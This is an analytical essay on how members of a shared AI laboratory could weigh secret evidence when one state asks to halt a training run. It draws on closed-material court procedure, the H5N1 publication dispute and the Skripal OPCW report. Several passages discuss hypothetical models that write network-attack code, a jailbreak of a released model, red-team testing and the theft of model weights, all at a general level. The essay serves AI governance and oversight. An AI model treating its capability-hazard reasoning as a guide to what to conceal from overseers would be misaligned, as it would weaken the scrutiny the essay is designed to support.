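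The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body gave a clearer answer in *Canada – Aircraft* in 1999. Brazil had accused Canada of subsidising exports of regional aircraft. A panel asked Canada for details of how one sale was financed, and Canada refused because it considered the panel's confidentiality procedures too weak. The Appellate Body held that members must answer such requests and that a panel may draw an adverse inference if they do not. It added that such an inference is not a punishment and must follow from all the facts on record. The panel had not drawn one, and the Appellate Body let this stand, although it said that it might well have decided otherwise.

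In none of these decisions was a refusal sufficient proof on its own. A refusal is more persuasive when other evidence supports the same conclusion and the refusing party has no better explanation. C's refusal to let inspectors examine its backup server would be weak evidence if the server also held military files, but stronger if the laboratory's logs showed an unexplained transfer to that server and C had turned down a search limited to copies of the weights.

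The same reasoning applies to A. Suppose the other members think it equally likely that A is honest or bluffing. A bluffer will always say that its ally refused to release the report, and suppose an honest A would also have to say so eight times in ten. Hearing this claim raises the chance of a bluff only from 50 to about 56 per cent. Suppose the members instead ask A to let a cleared reader confirm with F that the report exists. If a bluffer would always decline and an honest A would decline one time in four, A's refusal raises the chance of a bluff from 50 to 80 per cent. The members can therefore learn more by asking for something that an honest claimant could usually provide.

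### What A can do with its ally's report

The laboratory could count only evidence that F is willing to release. C would then have evidence to respond to, and A could not support a claim by inventing a report from an unnamed friend. A would also have a reason to press F for consent. Without such a rule, states may too readily cite a supplier's control over evidence as a reason to withhold it. Lubanga's lawyers told the court that one document covered by a confidentiality agreement had been public all along, and that the United Nations had given no specific reasons for secrecy.

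But this rule would punish A for F's decision. F has no duty to the laboratory, and its refusal is almost no evidence of whether the report is true. The rule would also give A a reason to present F's report as its own work, which would break A's promise to F and mislead the cleared readers about the source. And if A is right, the members would lose the weights because a state outside the laboratory was slow to reply.

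How much F must release should depend on what A wants the laboratory to do. Courts already use confidential documents to find other evidence, so an unreleased report could justify a search of the access logs. It could also support a short pause, if the members have agreed to grant one on a single member's word. A long halt should require evidence that F has released or the search has found. A might still lose some claims it made honestly, but it would have had time to look for other proof.

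A can also ask F for a narrower release. F might refuse to send B the report but let one cleared reader see it at F's embassy, or it might confirm a single fact, such as which server C plans to use. The reader could tell A exactly which fact matters, so that F only has to consider releasing one sentence instead of the whole document. The Lubanga judges' objections apply here too, so the reader would need access for as long as the halt lasted, and a second reader would have to be able to check the first one's reasons against the original.

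The request may take too long. In October 2007 the ICC prosecutor was waiting for answers about more than 500 documents, and the judges did not get full access to the disputed ones until a year later. A should therefore settle the terms in advance. For example, it could ask F to agree that cleared readers may see any report on which A bases a halt claim. F might then send A fewer reports, especially about C. A would have to decide whether being able to show reports to readers is worth receiving fewer of them.

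## Secret hearings, special advocates and the minimum summary

Even if F lets a cleared reader see its report, C has had no chance to answer it. The reader may conclude that C's engineer was rehearsing a theft, when C could have explained that the transfer was a scheduled test. British judges face a similar problem when somebody sues the government and the important evidence comes from an intelligence service. Since 2013 they have been able to decide such cases partly on closed material, which is evidence that the judge sees but the opposing party does not. A special advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance, also sees the evidence and argues for the excluded party.

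### Leaving secret evidence out of the case

The older method is public interest immunity. A minister certifies that disclosing a document would harm the public interest, and a judge weighs that harm against the needs of justice. If the judge upholds the certificate, neither side may rely on the document, and the judge must decide the case as if it did not exist.

Leaving secret evidence out of a case can hurt either side. Suppose a man claims that British officers helped a foreign government to kidnap him. The intelligence files might show that the officers had never heard of him, or that they passed on the details of his flight. Without the files, neither side can prove its case. Ministers complained that they were paying claimants they might have defeated, because defending the claims would have meant revealing secrets.

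In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled in *Al Rawi* that judges had no power to hear secret evidence in an ordinary claim for damages, and that only Parliament could decide whether to give them one. Parliament gave them that power in the Justice and Security Act 2013. The retired judge Sir Duncan Ouseley wrote in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022) that the government had presented the choice as "justice through a closed material procedure or no justice at all". JUSTICE, a British legal charity, considers the procedure inherently unfair. Public interest immunity also remains available. Tomkins, in *Justice and Security in the United Kingdom*, describes a third route, the secret hearings of a tribunal that deals with complaints about the intelligence services.

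If the laboratory copied public interest immunity, the members would ignore F's report and decide on the access logs alone. C would not have to answer an accusation it could not see. But if F had also reported that C's officials later dropped the plan, the members would have to ignore that too.

### A case from application to judgment

The home secretary might cancel a man's passport because an informant says the man intends to join an armed group abroad, and the man might then ask the High Court to overturn the decision. Ouseley listed 19 such challenges to official decisions in England and Wales, 11 of which concerned passports or travel documents.

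The home secretary applies for a declaration that the court may consider closed material. The man could apply too, and the judge can act without an application. Before applying, the home secretary must have considered claiming public interest immunity but need not have claimed it. The judge must be satisfied that somebody would otherwise have to disclose relevant material whose disclosure would damage national security, and that a declaration is in the interests of the "fair and effective administration of justice". Harm to foreign relations or the economy can justify public interest immunity, but it is not enough for a declaration.

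The government's original bill required the judge to make the declaration whenever the conditions were met. In UK Human Rights Blog's *Government has still not made case for “inherently unfair” secret trials* (2012), special advocates objected that judges would have to do this even if they thought public interest immunity would allow a fair trial. Parliament gave judges discretion to refuse, but Ouseley found that no judge had used it.

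After the declaration, the two sides and the judge still have to settle which documents stay secret. The government gives all the relevant material to the judge and the special advocate, and gives the man whatever it considers harmless. The advocate lists further passages that the man ought to see, perhaps because a newspaper has already reported the fact or because a sentence would be safe without a name. The two sides agree on much of the list, and the judge rules on the rest. The judge must let the government withhold anything that would damage national security, but must also consider ordering a gist, a summary that gives the man the substance without the protected detail. Sometimes the lawyers instead approve a question for the man, such as where he spent a certain week, to point him to an issue without revealing why it matters.

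If the judge decides that the government may not withhold a document, the government can still refuse to hand it over. The judge can then forbid it to rely on the document or, if the document would help the man, make it concede the point. The government told Ouseley that it had never refused. After the disclosure stage the judge must reconsider the declaration, but no judge had revoked one.

The man and his own lawyers attend the open parts of the hearing. They leave before the closed parts, where the special advocate can cross-examine officials and call witnesses. Ouseley knew of only one case in which an advocate had called an expert, and none in which a claimant's side had called any other witness in closed session.

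The advocate's greatest difficulty is talking to the man. They can speak freely until the advocate receives the closed material, when, as Ouseley puts it, "the shutters come down". The man can still send information, but the advocate needs the court's permission to reply with anything more than an acknowledgement, and the government sees the proposed message and may object. So the man has to guess at the outset what his advocate will need. If the closed material includes a claim that he met a recruiter in a café on 3 March, the advocate cannot ask him where he was that day without permission. When a case has two special advocates, one can delay reading the material and keep talking to him, but the one who has read it cannot pass on its contents.

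At the end the judge writes an open judgment for everyone and, where necessary, a closed one for only the government and the special advocate, so the man may lose for reasons he never reads. The government has five days to object to anything in the draft open judgment that it thinks would damage national security. The advocate can argue that parts of the closed judgment should go into the open one, and the judge decides.

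Some critics would prefer a confidentiality ring, in which the man's own lawyers see the evidence and promise not to tell him about it. Judges have considered this for national security material but never used it. The lawyers still could not ask their client about the evidence, and they might reveal something by falling silent at the wrong moment. A ring would be even harder to rely on in the laboratory, because a delegate from C would have to keep secrets from the government that employs them.

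### How much the excluded party must know

Courts have disagreed about how much of the case a gist must reveal, and whether a person is always entitled to one.

In *A v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights considered foreign nationals whom Britain had detained without trial as suspected terrorists. The court held that a special advocate could not make up for missing disclosure unless the detainee knew enough to give useful instructions. It was enough to tell a man that he had attended a training camp at a stated place between stated dates, even if all the evidence stayed secret, because he could offer an alibi or another reason for being there. General assertions were not enough if the case rested mainly on secret evidence. One detainee had seen evidence of large sums passing through his bank account, but not the evidence that supposedly connected the money to terrorism,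 so he could not challenge that connection. The court found that Britain had violated his rights.

A few months later the House of Lords applied this reasoning in *AF (No 3)* to control orders, which confined terrorism suspects to their homes for part of the day and restricted whom they could meet. A suspect must know enough about the allegations to give effective instructions about them, although the government need not reveal its sources. If disclosing that much would harm national security, the government must either accept the harm or drop that part of its case and perhaps lose. It could not avoid this requirement by arguing that its secret evidence was overwhelming, because a judge who has heard only one side may be convinced by facts that the suspect could have explained.

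The Supreme Court required less disclosure in *Tariq* (2011). Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer, lost his security clearance after police arrested two of his relatives in a terrorism investigation, and he claimed that the decision was discriminatory. The court held that an employment tribunal could consider secret evidence without giving him the minimum that *AF (No 3)* required, because he was seeking compensation and nobody had restricted his liberty. Lord Kerr dissented. Ouseley reports that judges have commonly taken the same approach to claims against the government under the 2013 Act.

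The Court of Justice of the European Union set a fixed minimum for disclosure in *ZZ* (2013). Britain had refused to readmit a French and Algerian citizen who had lived there for years. The court held that the government must tell him at least the essence of the grounds for its decision. The evidence could stay secret if disclosing it would endanger people or reveal how investigators work, but the government had to prove to a judge that secrecy was necessary.

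*Kadi II*, which the same court decided a few weeks later, is the most useful of these cases for a laboratory of several states. The European Union had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because a United Nations committee had listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda. European officials had the committee's summary of reasons but not the underlying evidence from governments. The court found most of the summary specific enough to answer. It rejected one allegation, that Kadi had owned firms in Albania that channelled money to extremists, because the summary did not identify the firms, the extremists or the dates. Kadi answered the specific allegations in detail, and he won because nobody produced evidence to contradict him. So even a detailed gist cannot support a decision if the accused gives a plausible answer and the accuser has no further evidence to show a judge.

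The minimum varies mainly because mistakes do different amounts of harm. A detainee who cannot correct an error stays in prison, whereas an officer who cannot prove discrimination goes without compensation. It also matters whether the government is imposing restrictions or defending a claim. In *AF (No 3)* it was imposing restrictions and had to justify them. When someone sues the government and a strict disclosure rule makes it concede, the claimant may win a case he should have lost.

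Nobody's liberty is at stake in the laboratory, but A is imposing a burden on C, as the British government was in *AF (No 3)*. For a three-day pause, the members could require A to disclose little more than the name of the work that must stop. For a halt of several months that depends on A's secret report, they should require enough for C to give its advocate useful instructions, because C may lose a model it has paid for and its partners' trust. If A's claim rests on a test result and accuses nobody, the gist must instead tell the affected members roughly what the model can do, so that they can say whether a safeguard would be enough without a halt.

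### What the Ouseley review found

The 2013 Act required a review of its first five years, from 25 June 2013 to 24 June 2018. Ouseley began the review in February 2021 and finished it that December, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Review of closed material procedure in the Justice and Security Act 2013*. He had to assess how the procedure worked, not whether it should exist. Official figures showed 54 applications for a declaration: 35 in England and Wales, 19 in Northern Ireland and none in Scotland. Judges had granted most of them.

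In the Ministry of Justice report he concluded that the Act was working broadly as Parliament had intended. Without closed material, several cases could not have gone to court or the government could not have defended them. Sometimes the secret evidence helped the government's opponents. Campaigners who challenged British arms sales to Saudi Arabia won in the Court of Appeal because closed material overcame the usual presumption that officials had acted properly. Under public interest immunity the same material would almost certainly have been excluded, and the campaigners would probably have lost.

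Ouseley's evidence is weaker on damages claims. A main reason for the Act was to let the government fight these claims, yet all but one had settled and none had gone to a full trial. The special advocates argued that the Act had therefore failed. Ouseley replied that the terms were confidential and nobody could know what would have happened without the Act. This is a fair answer, but it also makes it hard to confirm his own view that the settlements were probably better informed than before the Act. The claims tended to settle after the judge had ruled on disclosure and before the government had to hand anything over. That timing is consistent with the government preferring to pay rather than disclose, but both sides would also have had a clearer idea of their chances by then.

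The claimants' own lawyers in England and Wales sent the reviewer no evidence, so the main evidence on how the procedure treats the excluded party comes from the special advocates. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021) introduces a joint submission by 33 of them, who between them had experience of every case under the Act. They argued that the procedure can never be fair and can at best be less unfair than the alternatives. They also said that their power to call evidence was largely illusory, and that government checks on whether an advocate knew too much from earlier cases could take weeks, with no reasons given for the results. They reported that their support office had been short of staff for years and that they had no secure room of their own in Northern Ireland.

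Ministers had promised special advocates a searchable database of earlier closed judgments, so that they could find rulings that government lawyers might already know. The database had stopped working by about 2013. Judges later set up a library of paper copies at the Royal Courts of Justice in London. When Ouseley inspected it, no special advocate, government lawyer or judge had ever used it.

Ouseley made 20 recommendations. He wanted the government to provide the database and proper support, most urgently in Northern Ireland. He also wanted special advocates to be able to raise arguments that the claimant could not know about, and to attend settlement talks. In those talks, the government could use its knowledge of how strong its secret evidence was, and nobody on the claimant's side could correct it.

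The government responded in the Ministry of Justice's *Closed Material Procedure* (2024). It agreed to propose rules that would let advocates make closed arguments, and to formalise a confidential channel for their messages to claimants. It promised a database of full judgments as well as summaries, but gave no date, and it had begun looking for an office in Belfast. It refused to let advocates attend settlement talks, saying that these deal with open matters and take place in buildings that are not secure. It also insisted on a check of the advocate's past cases for every appointment, although Ouseley had thought these checks need not be automatic.

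By then many advocates had stopped taking new cases. A group of 25, including 16 senior barristers, had told the attorney general of their decision on 15 April 2024, according to McCullough (2024), himself a special advocate. After reading the response, McCullough complained in *Washed-up* (2024) that even the recommendations the government had accepted lacked firm dates or concrete steps, and said he would not return until ministers had implemented Ouseley's report. On 1 July almost every advocate on the official list wrote to the attorney general about the continuing failures (UK Human Rights Blog, 2024). A general election followed three days later, so the promised changes fell to a new government.

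The advocates' withdrawal seriously threatens the procedure because the government may not rely on closed material at a hearing unless the excluded party has a special advocate. A laboratory that copied this safeguard would also have to pay its advocates, give them a secure place to work and let them read earlier rulings. Otherwise the advocates could block every halt claim, even a sound one, by resigning.

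### A court without a trusted judge

A British minister can give a secret file to a High Court judge, who is an official of the same state. The laboratory case has no equivalent judge, because A would hesitate to show its file to anyone C trusts, and C would not accept a decision by A's judge. Iran's complaint that it could not answer documents it had not seen was also harder to resolve because no court accepted by both Iran and its accusers was reading the documents on Iran's behalf.

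Readers from states outside the laboratory are the most likely substitute. A retired judge from a neutral country might satisfy C, but A would worry that an intelligence service could put pressure on the judge after the case. A would feel safer with a reader from F, which already has the report, but C would object to that reader more than to almost anyone. The laboratory's standing panel could draw its readers from several outside countries, with two readers examining each claim. A would still be taking a risk that a British minister does not, so it might send the panel only its less sensitive claims.

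The reader who decides should not also argue for C, because someone who must reach a verdict tends to stop looking for objections once the file seems convincing, and an advocate has to keep looking. C should choose its own advocate from the panel, since C needs to trust the advocate's loyalty and A needs to trust the advocate's discretion. In Britain the attorney general, a member of the government, appoints the special advocate. If A had that power in the laboratory, C would probably refuse to cooperate, and without information from C the advocate could do little except point out gaps in the file.

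One advocate for all the affected members would be cheaper, and fewer people would see the secret. This would work well when A's evidence is a test result, because B, C, D and E all want to know whether the model is dangerous and whether something short of a halt would be enough. But it would work badly when A accuses C. The advocate might find that the best answer for B, D and E is to exclude C's staff and let the run continue, which is the worst outcome for C. Or evidence in the file might clear C's government and implicate an engineer from D. One lawyer cannot then represent both C and D honestly. C should therefore have its own advocate whenever it is accused, and the others can rely on the reader's conclusion or share a second advocate.

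The British limits on contact would be harder on C than on the man with the cancelled passport, because he knows his own movements, while C's delegate may not know what hundreds of staff have been doing on the laboratory's servers. Before any claim arrives, C could give its advocate information such as a calendar of planned transfers and the names of people who can explain them. Having two advocates would also help C, since one could keep asking C's engineers ordinary questions while the other read A's file. A may suspect that the advocate who read the file prompted those questions, so the members should forbid the two advocates to speak to each other until the case is over.

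British judges can press the government to disclose evidence because it may lose the case if it refuses. The laboratory could put the same pressure on A without having any power over it. If the reader decided that C was entitled to a fuller gist, A could refuse to supply it, but the halt would then end on a fixed date. The members would have to write this rule beforehand.

They would also have to work much faster. Ouseley found that the disclosure stage alone could take several months, including arguments over individual documents and a search of several departments' files. A panel with only a week could not examine A's files in that way. It could settle a gist of a few sentences in a day or two and leave arguments about the underlying documents until the run has paused.

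### Two gists of the same claim

Suppose A's secret file on C contains the following. An official who attended Monday's meeting of 12 people says that C's government has decided to copy the weights and use them to attack computer networks. An engineer from C rehearsed the transfer on the night of the 3rd by sending large dummy files through a particular backup server. The real transfer will take place on the 14th. The official heard about the rehearsal only from a colleague. A asks for the training run to stop.

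A might offer C this gist:

> A has reliable information that a member of the laboratory intends to misuse the model. Continuing the training run would create a serious risk to international security.

C can deny this but cannot disprove it, because the gist does not identify the act, the period or even the member, and C does not know which records to look for. Its advocate would read the file without useful instructions. The gist has the same fault as the allegation about Albanian firms in *Kadi II*, and C would know little more about A's reasons than Anthropic could learn from the Fable 5 order. B, D and E could not tell from the gist whether they should be questioning their own staff.

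The panel could instead require this one:

> A believes that C's government has decided to remove the weights from the laboratory without the other members' consent and use them to attack computer networks. A believes that a member of C's staff prepared for this during the first ten days of this month by testing whether very large files could leave through the backup system. A did not learn of the test from anyone who says they saw it. A asks for the run to stop until the members have secured the saved copies.

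C can now answer the allegation by producing a work order showing that the transfers were a scheduled test, or by identifying the engineer and offering that person for questioning. If the logs show no large transfers in those ten days, its advocate can argue that A's source is wrong about the rehearsal and may be wrong about the rest. C can also propose that the members block exports of the saved copies and let the run continue, since A's stated fear is theft. The third sentence hurts A's case, but the reader should insist on including it because C is entitled to know of a weakness it could not discover itself.

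The second gist omits the meeting, the server's name, the night of the rehearsal and the date of the planned theft. It also does not indicate whether the information came from a person or an intercepted message. C can look for large transfers over ten days without any of these details.

It may still endanger the informant, because C can now focus on the people who knew about the backup system. The danger is much smaller if the laboratory's logs also recorded the rehearsal, because A could have learned of it from the security staff. The reader should therefore search the logs before settling the gist, and prefer facts that A could have learned in several ways. The special advocate can help by suggesting another fact that would be equally useful to C.

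Separating an allegation from its source has been easier in court cases than it would be in the laboratory's case. Many people may have seen a man at a training camp, so an accuser can give the place and dates without identifying any of them. But perhaps only the 12 people at the meeting heard what C's officials intend to do, and C cannot use an alibi to rebut a claim about intentions. C can therefore answer a gist about a plan only if the gist includes some preparation that left a trace, such as a transfer, a purchase or a change in somebody's access rights.

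If the file contains no such preparation, or if so few people knew of it that mentioning it would expose the informant, no gist will be both safe to disclose and specific enough for the laboratory to answer. A would then have to reveal more or give up a long halt, the same kind of choice that *AF (No 3)* forced on the British government. It could still ask for a short pause and try to support the claim with evidence from the laboratory's logs instead.

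## Technical detail that is dangerous in anyone's hands

A gist can protect an informant because C needs to know what the accusation is but not who made it. A's other secret, the attack code that the half-trained model wrote during A's test, is harder to summarise safely. It contains no names to remove, and the lines that would convince a reader would also let that reader attack somebody.

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. This covers nearly everything A wants to hide, so his narrower categories are more useful. An enemy hazard arises when information would make an enemy stronger. The design of A's tests is an example, since it would help C but a neutral country could do little harm with it. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal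 pathogen or, in this case, the attack code.

To tell the two apart, A can ask whether it would still worry about showing a document to B if B could guarantee that C would never see it. If so, the document probably contains hazardous detail. The other members should ask A the same question, because a state that just wants to hide how it tests models could also claim that a document is too dangerous to show anyone. Bostrom's paper can't settle such an argument, because it lists ways information can do harm without estimating how common or serious they are.

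### Remedies that only work between rivals

Rivals can sometimes settle a dispute over secrets by trading them. If A and C show each other how they test models, each gives up one advantage and gains another. But if they trade attack code, each ends up with two weapons, and more people can leak each one. The balance between A and C may not change, but everyone else is in more danger.

Wide expert review has a similar drawback. A could show its test designs to fifty specialists in neutral countries if none of them reports to C, but every extra reader of hazardous detail adds to the risk. In October 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, sent two papers on a dangerous virus to eight of its members. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, the board soon brought in the rest of its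 22 voting members and two dozen non-voting members and advisers. If each reader independently had a one in 100 chance of leaking the papers, going from eight readers to 46 would raise the chance of at least one leak from about 8 to 37 per cent. The real risk per reader was probably much lower, but the total would still rise with each added reader.

Governments also open old files once the secrets in them are no longer sensitive, for example because an informant has retired or a test method is out of date. Instructions for making a pathogen, however, stay dangerous for as long as people have no good defence against it. Attack code is a partial exception because it loses most of its value once the software's owners have repaired the flaw it uses. A state could therefore promise to publish the code after the repair instead of on a fixed date. NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza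 H5N1 Research* (2012) similarly suggests that scientists might delay reporting a finding until countermeasures are widely available.

### The bird flu papers

The two papers concerned H5N1, a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012) reports that the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 604 human cases and 357 deaths by May 2012. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin, both with US government funding, had each altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. According to the background paper *Making avian influenza aerosol-transmissible in mammals* (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2012), Fouchier had announced his result at a conference in Malta in September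 2011, though he reportedly declined to say which mutations were responsible. Other scientists therefore already knew that this could be done when the board read the papers, and only the details were still secret.

In November 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government agreed the following month. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) said that officials were working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them. The recommendations were not binding. The editors of *Nature* and *Science*, which had received the papers, would consider leaving the details out only if the relevant researchers could still get them.

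Nobody managed to build the system. GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains that one obstacle was the law on exporting technology with military uses. These controls normally exempt basic research, but only while scientists share it openly. When the two teams agreed to limit who could read their work, they lost the exemption, and both American and Dutch controls applied. Foreign experts who attended the board's next meeting could read the revised papers only under special licences from both governments, and had to hand back their copies.

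At a WHO meeting in February 2012, 22 experts decided that redaction would not work for these papers. One reason, according to The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012), was that nobody could quickly set up and regulate a way of sharing the missing parts under so many national and international rules. According to Gottron and Shea, secrecy might also have led some countries to send fewer flu samples. Under an international agreement, countries that supply samples can expect to share in the benefits of research on them, and some might have seen secret results as a breach of that agreement.

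At the end of March the board changed its position, voting unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing the data and methods in Fouchier's after further revision. By then the authors had explained that ferrets infected through the air did not die. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the papers would not enable misuse in the near term and might help health officials recognise dangerous strains. It also feared that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States appeared to be withholding health information. The board had received new data that were not public and a classified briefing, so outsiders could not fully check its reasons. The six dissenters, who had read the same papers, thought Fouchier's would help someone misuse the research and would be of little immediate use to health officials.

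The lack of a system for restricting access also influenced the decision, although accounts differ on what the NSABB heard about it. Board member Michael Imperiale told NPR that officials had said it would be impossible to share the details with some people and not others, which seemed to leave a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. In its November report, the board wrote that officials had not yet found a suitable system but were still looking. Either way, the board could not have the arrangement it originally wanted. Some members may have been choosing the less bad of two options, so the board's reversal is weaker evidence that the details were harmless than the vote suggests.

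Fouchier still needed the Dutch government's permission to send his paper abroad. He first said he would submit it without a licence, then applied for one and received it on 27 April. Both papers appeared by the end of June. *Nature*'s editors announced that in future they would not consider redacting key details or restricting access to a paper. In November 2012 the board reported that there was still no way to share such findings only with selected people who needed them.

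The laboratory's members would therefore have to set up their access system, including the legal permissions, before anyone needs it. A might want to show the attack code to a reader from D and find that A's own export law forbids it. A standing licence for the cleared readers would avoid a delay of weeks. The members should also expect readers to disagree even with full access, so they need a decision rule. Eighteen experts read everything about Fouchier's experiment and split two to one.

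### What Britain let Russia read

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Britain accused Russia and asked the OPCW to identify the chemical independently. The OPCW's team took its own blood and environmental samples and kept a record of everyone who handled them.

The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) told the public that these samples confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and that the chemical was of high purity, but did not name it. A classified report available to all member states, including Russia, gave the name and structure.

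Britain had asked for this. In *OPCW Executive Council meeting*, his statement as Britain's representative, Wilson (2018) said that every member had received the same unredacted report as Britain. Britain believed that Russia had made the agent, so the report was unlikely to teach Russia much about it. Withholding the report would have let Russia complain, as Iran has, that it could not answer evidence it had not seen. The classification could still keep the agent's structure from the public, though not from member governments.

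The full report was soon useful in an argument. Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, said a leading laboratory had identified the chemical as BZ, a different substance. Wilson answered that all four OPCW laboratories had found the nerve agent and none had found BZ in the Salisbury samples. Other member governments could check this against the full report, but newspaper readers had only the public summary, which did not say what the laboratories had found.

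The OPCW's analysis did not show which country had made the agent, so Britain relied partly on intelligence about Russia's chemical weapons programme. Wilson described Britain's conclusions from that intelligence but did not reveal its sources. Russia therefore received the hazardous technical detail but not the information that might have exposed an informant, and the public received neither.

A could treat part of its capability finding as Britain treated the chemical's name. C has the same model, so telling C that the model can break into networks reveals little that C could not discover itself. The attack code is more dangerous to share than a nerve agent's structure, because someone with working code may only need to run it, while making the agent also takes materials, equipment and considerable skill. A should not send the code to every member just because the OPCW sent its report to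 every member.

### What developers and governments disclose in 2026

AI developers separate findings from details in a similar way. When they release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a report on how they tested the model and what they found. For biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, they typically describe the kind of task, give some scores and judge whether the model would help an attacker enough to need stronger safeguards. They tend to leave out the prompts and answers that would help an attacker. Government testers may see more before a launch, as they did when Anthropic submitted Fable 5's safeguards to them.

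In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic described the jailbreak in general terms but did not publish the technique. Others could follow the argument about severity, but they had to decide whether to trust Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who had read Amazon's report.

Rival governments would have to agree on what to leave out of what they share. Shortly before Trump met Xi in Beijing in May, Singer (2026) advised the two countries, in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, to discuss how they test models for extreme risks. They could compare ways of organising red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. But Singer says neither side should explain how it tries to prompt models into disclosing sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge it has fed into models in fields such as biology, where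 that knowledge could increase the danger. Singer also wants American officials to work closely with AI companies, partly to avoid accidentally revealing commercial or national security secrets, while bearing in mind that the companies have their own interests.

This advice still allows the two sides to compare conclusions. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the results similar to his company's. One executive's remark is not a systematic comparison, but it suggests how A could support a claim without handing over its prompts. If C's testers devise their own prompts and reach the same result, C has little reason to doubt A's finding. The laboratory could also run A's test under seal, so the members learn the result without seeing how A obtained it.

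Singer was writing about countries with separate models. In the laboratory, C can prompt the same model as A, so keeping A's prompts secret may only delay C until it finds others that work as well. The delay is still useful if the members use it to restrict access to the dangerous copy.

### The least a halt claim must say

State A can leave out its methods and still give the other members enough to act on. They need to know which system A is worried about and which step A wants to stop, or they would have to shut down everything to comply. They also need to know the class of harm so that they can consult the right experts and perhaps suggest a safeguard that would make the halt unnecessary. "Attacks on computer networks" is usually specific enough, so A need not identify the vulnerable software.

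They also need to know how severe the harm could be, because they have to weigh it against what they would lose by stopping. The NSABB's November 2012 report lists four attributes of bird flu research that may call for restricted communication. A could adapt them by describing how much harm the model might do, how soon, whether defences exist, and how much additional knowledge and skill an attacker would need. A can state each of these in a phrase without explaining how the attack works.

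Finally, A should state how confident it is in its test result and how confident it is that the result would hold outside the test. It may be sure of the first and much less sure of the second. The bird flu researchers had this problem because a virus that spreads between ferrets may behave differently in people. Likewise, a model that breaks into a test network might fail against a real one that staff are defending. A should also say what its evidence cannot show. After a second poisoning in 2018, in Amesbury, near Salisbury, the OPCW (2018) reported in a public summary that the chemical was the same but that it could not tell from the samples whether the chemical came from the same batch.

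A claim based on A's test might read:

> The copy of the model saved on the 9th can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. A person with ordinary computing skills could use it to shut down several hospitals within days, and no adequate defence is available yet. A's testers succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on a test network, but they have not tried a network with staff defending it. A asks the laboratory to stop training the model and to run this copy only in tests that the members have agreed to.

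C could reply that the test network was unrealistic, or D could offer to keep the copy on computers with no outside connection while training continues. A dishonest member could write the same paragraph, but the others could test its specific claim. If the copy failed in 20 attempts under similar conditions, A would have to explain why.

Howard Lutnick's 12 June letter to Anthropic identified the two models and the access that had to stop, but gave no reasons. Anthropic could obey such an order within hours, but had no way to tell from the letter whether a better safeguard would have satisfied the government.

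### When the existence of the finding is the secret

The example is fairly safe to circulate because people already expect frontier models to become good at hacking, but some findings are more sensitive. Bostrom uses the term "idea hazard" for a general idea that creates a risk even without detailed data. Merely showing that something is possible can encourage others to try it. He also describes an "attention hazard", where the harm comes from drawing attention to an idea that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many possible methods to consider, and a warning about one of them shortens the search.

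Suppose A's testers find that the model has worked out how to cause an epidemic using an approach that specialists dismissed years ago. The approach is described in old journals, so A would reveal no new data by mentioning it, but it would tell every biologist among its readers that the specialists were wrong to dismiss it.

The more precisely A names the class of harm, the more it reveals. Suppose a hostile research team has 200 possible approaches and can investigate ten a year, so checking them all would take 20 years. If A says only that the danger is biological, the team is no better off, because it was already looking at biology. If A names a branch of biology that contains 20 of the approaches, the search would take two years. If it names the approach, the team needs about five weeks. A should therefore use a category broad enough that people already worry about it. The members would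 consult biologists in any case, and the cleared readers can learn which branch it is.

The rest of the claim can still reveal the secret. If C hears that the copy saved on the 9th contains dangerous knowledge about biology, C's staff can ask that copy for it. The laboratory should lock the copy before telling the members anything, and A should lose access along with everyone else. A request to remove one set of biology papers from the training data would also identify the branch, while a request to stop the whole run would not.

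Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An unexplained emergency stop could likewise lead C's scientists to infer that A had found something valuable. To make a stop less noticeable, the laboratory could schedule short safety pauses in every training run, and the readers could examine A's finding during one of them. The members would have to accept many pauses in which nobody found anything, and an unusually long one would still stand out.

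Sometimes it is worth revealing that a danger is possible, despite the risk. The NSABB wanted the central bird flu finding published even when it wanted the methods withheld, because scientists had not known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, and governments could use that knowledge to prepare. A should warn those who could have a defence ready before an attacker learned to use the idea, such as vaccine makers or software companies. If no defence is in sight, a wide warning mostly helps the attacker.

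In the worst case, naming even the broad class of harm would reveal too much, because the model has found a kind of attack that nobody was considering. A could then tell the members only the system, the severity, its confidence and the step to stop, and give the class of harm to two cleared readers. The readers would be taking a risk, since knowing a dangerous secret can make a person a target. The members would know almost as little as Anthropic did on 12 June and could not suggest a safeguard. They should accept such a claim only as grounds for a pause of a few days, while the readers decide whether A needed to withhold the class of harm. If the readers think A could safely have named it, A should have to add it to the claim or let the work resume.

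## Showing that a finding is true without handing it over

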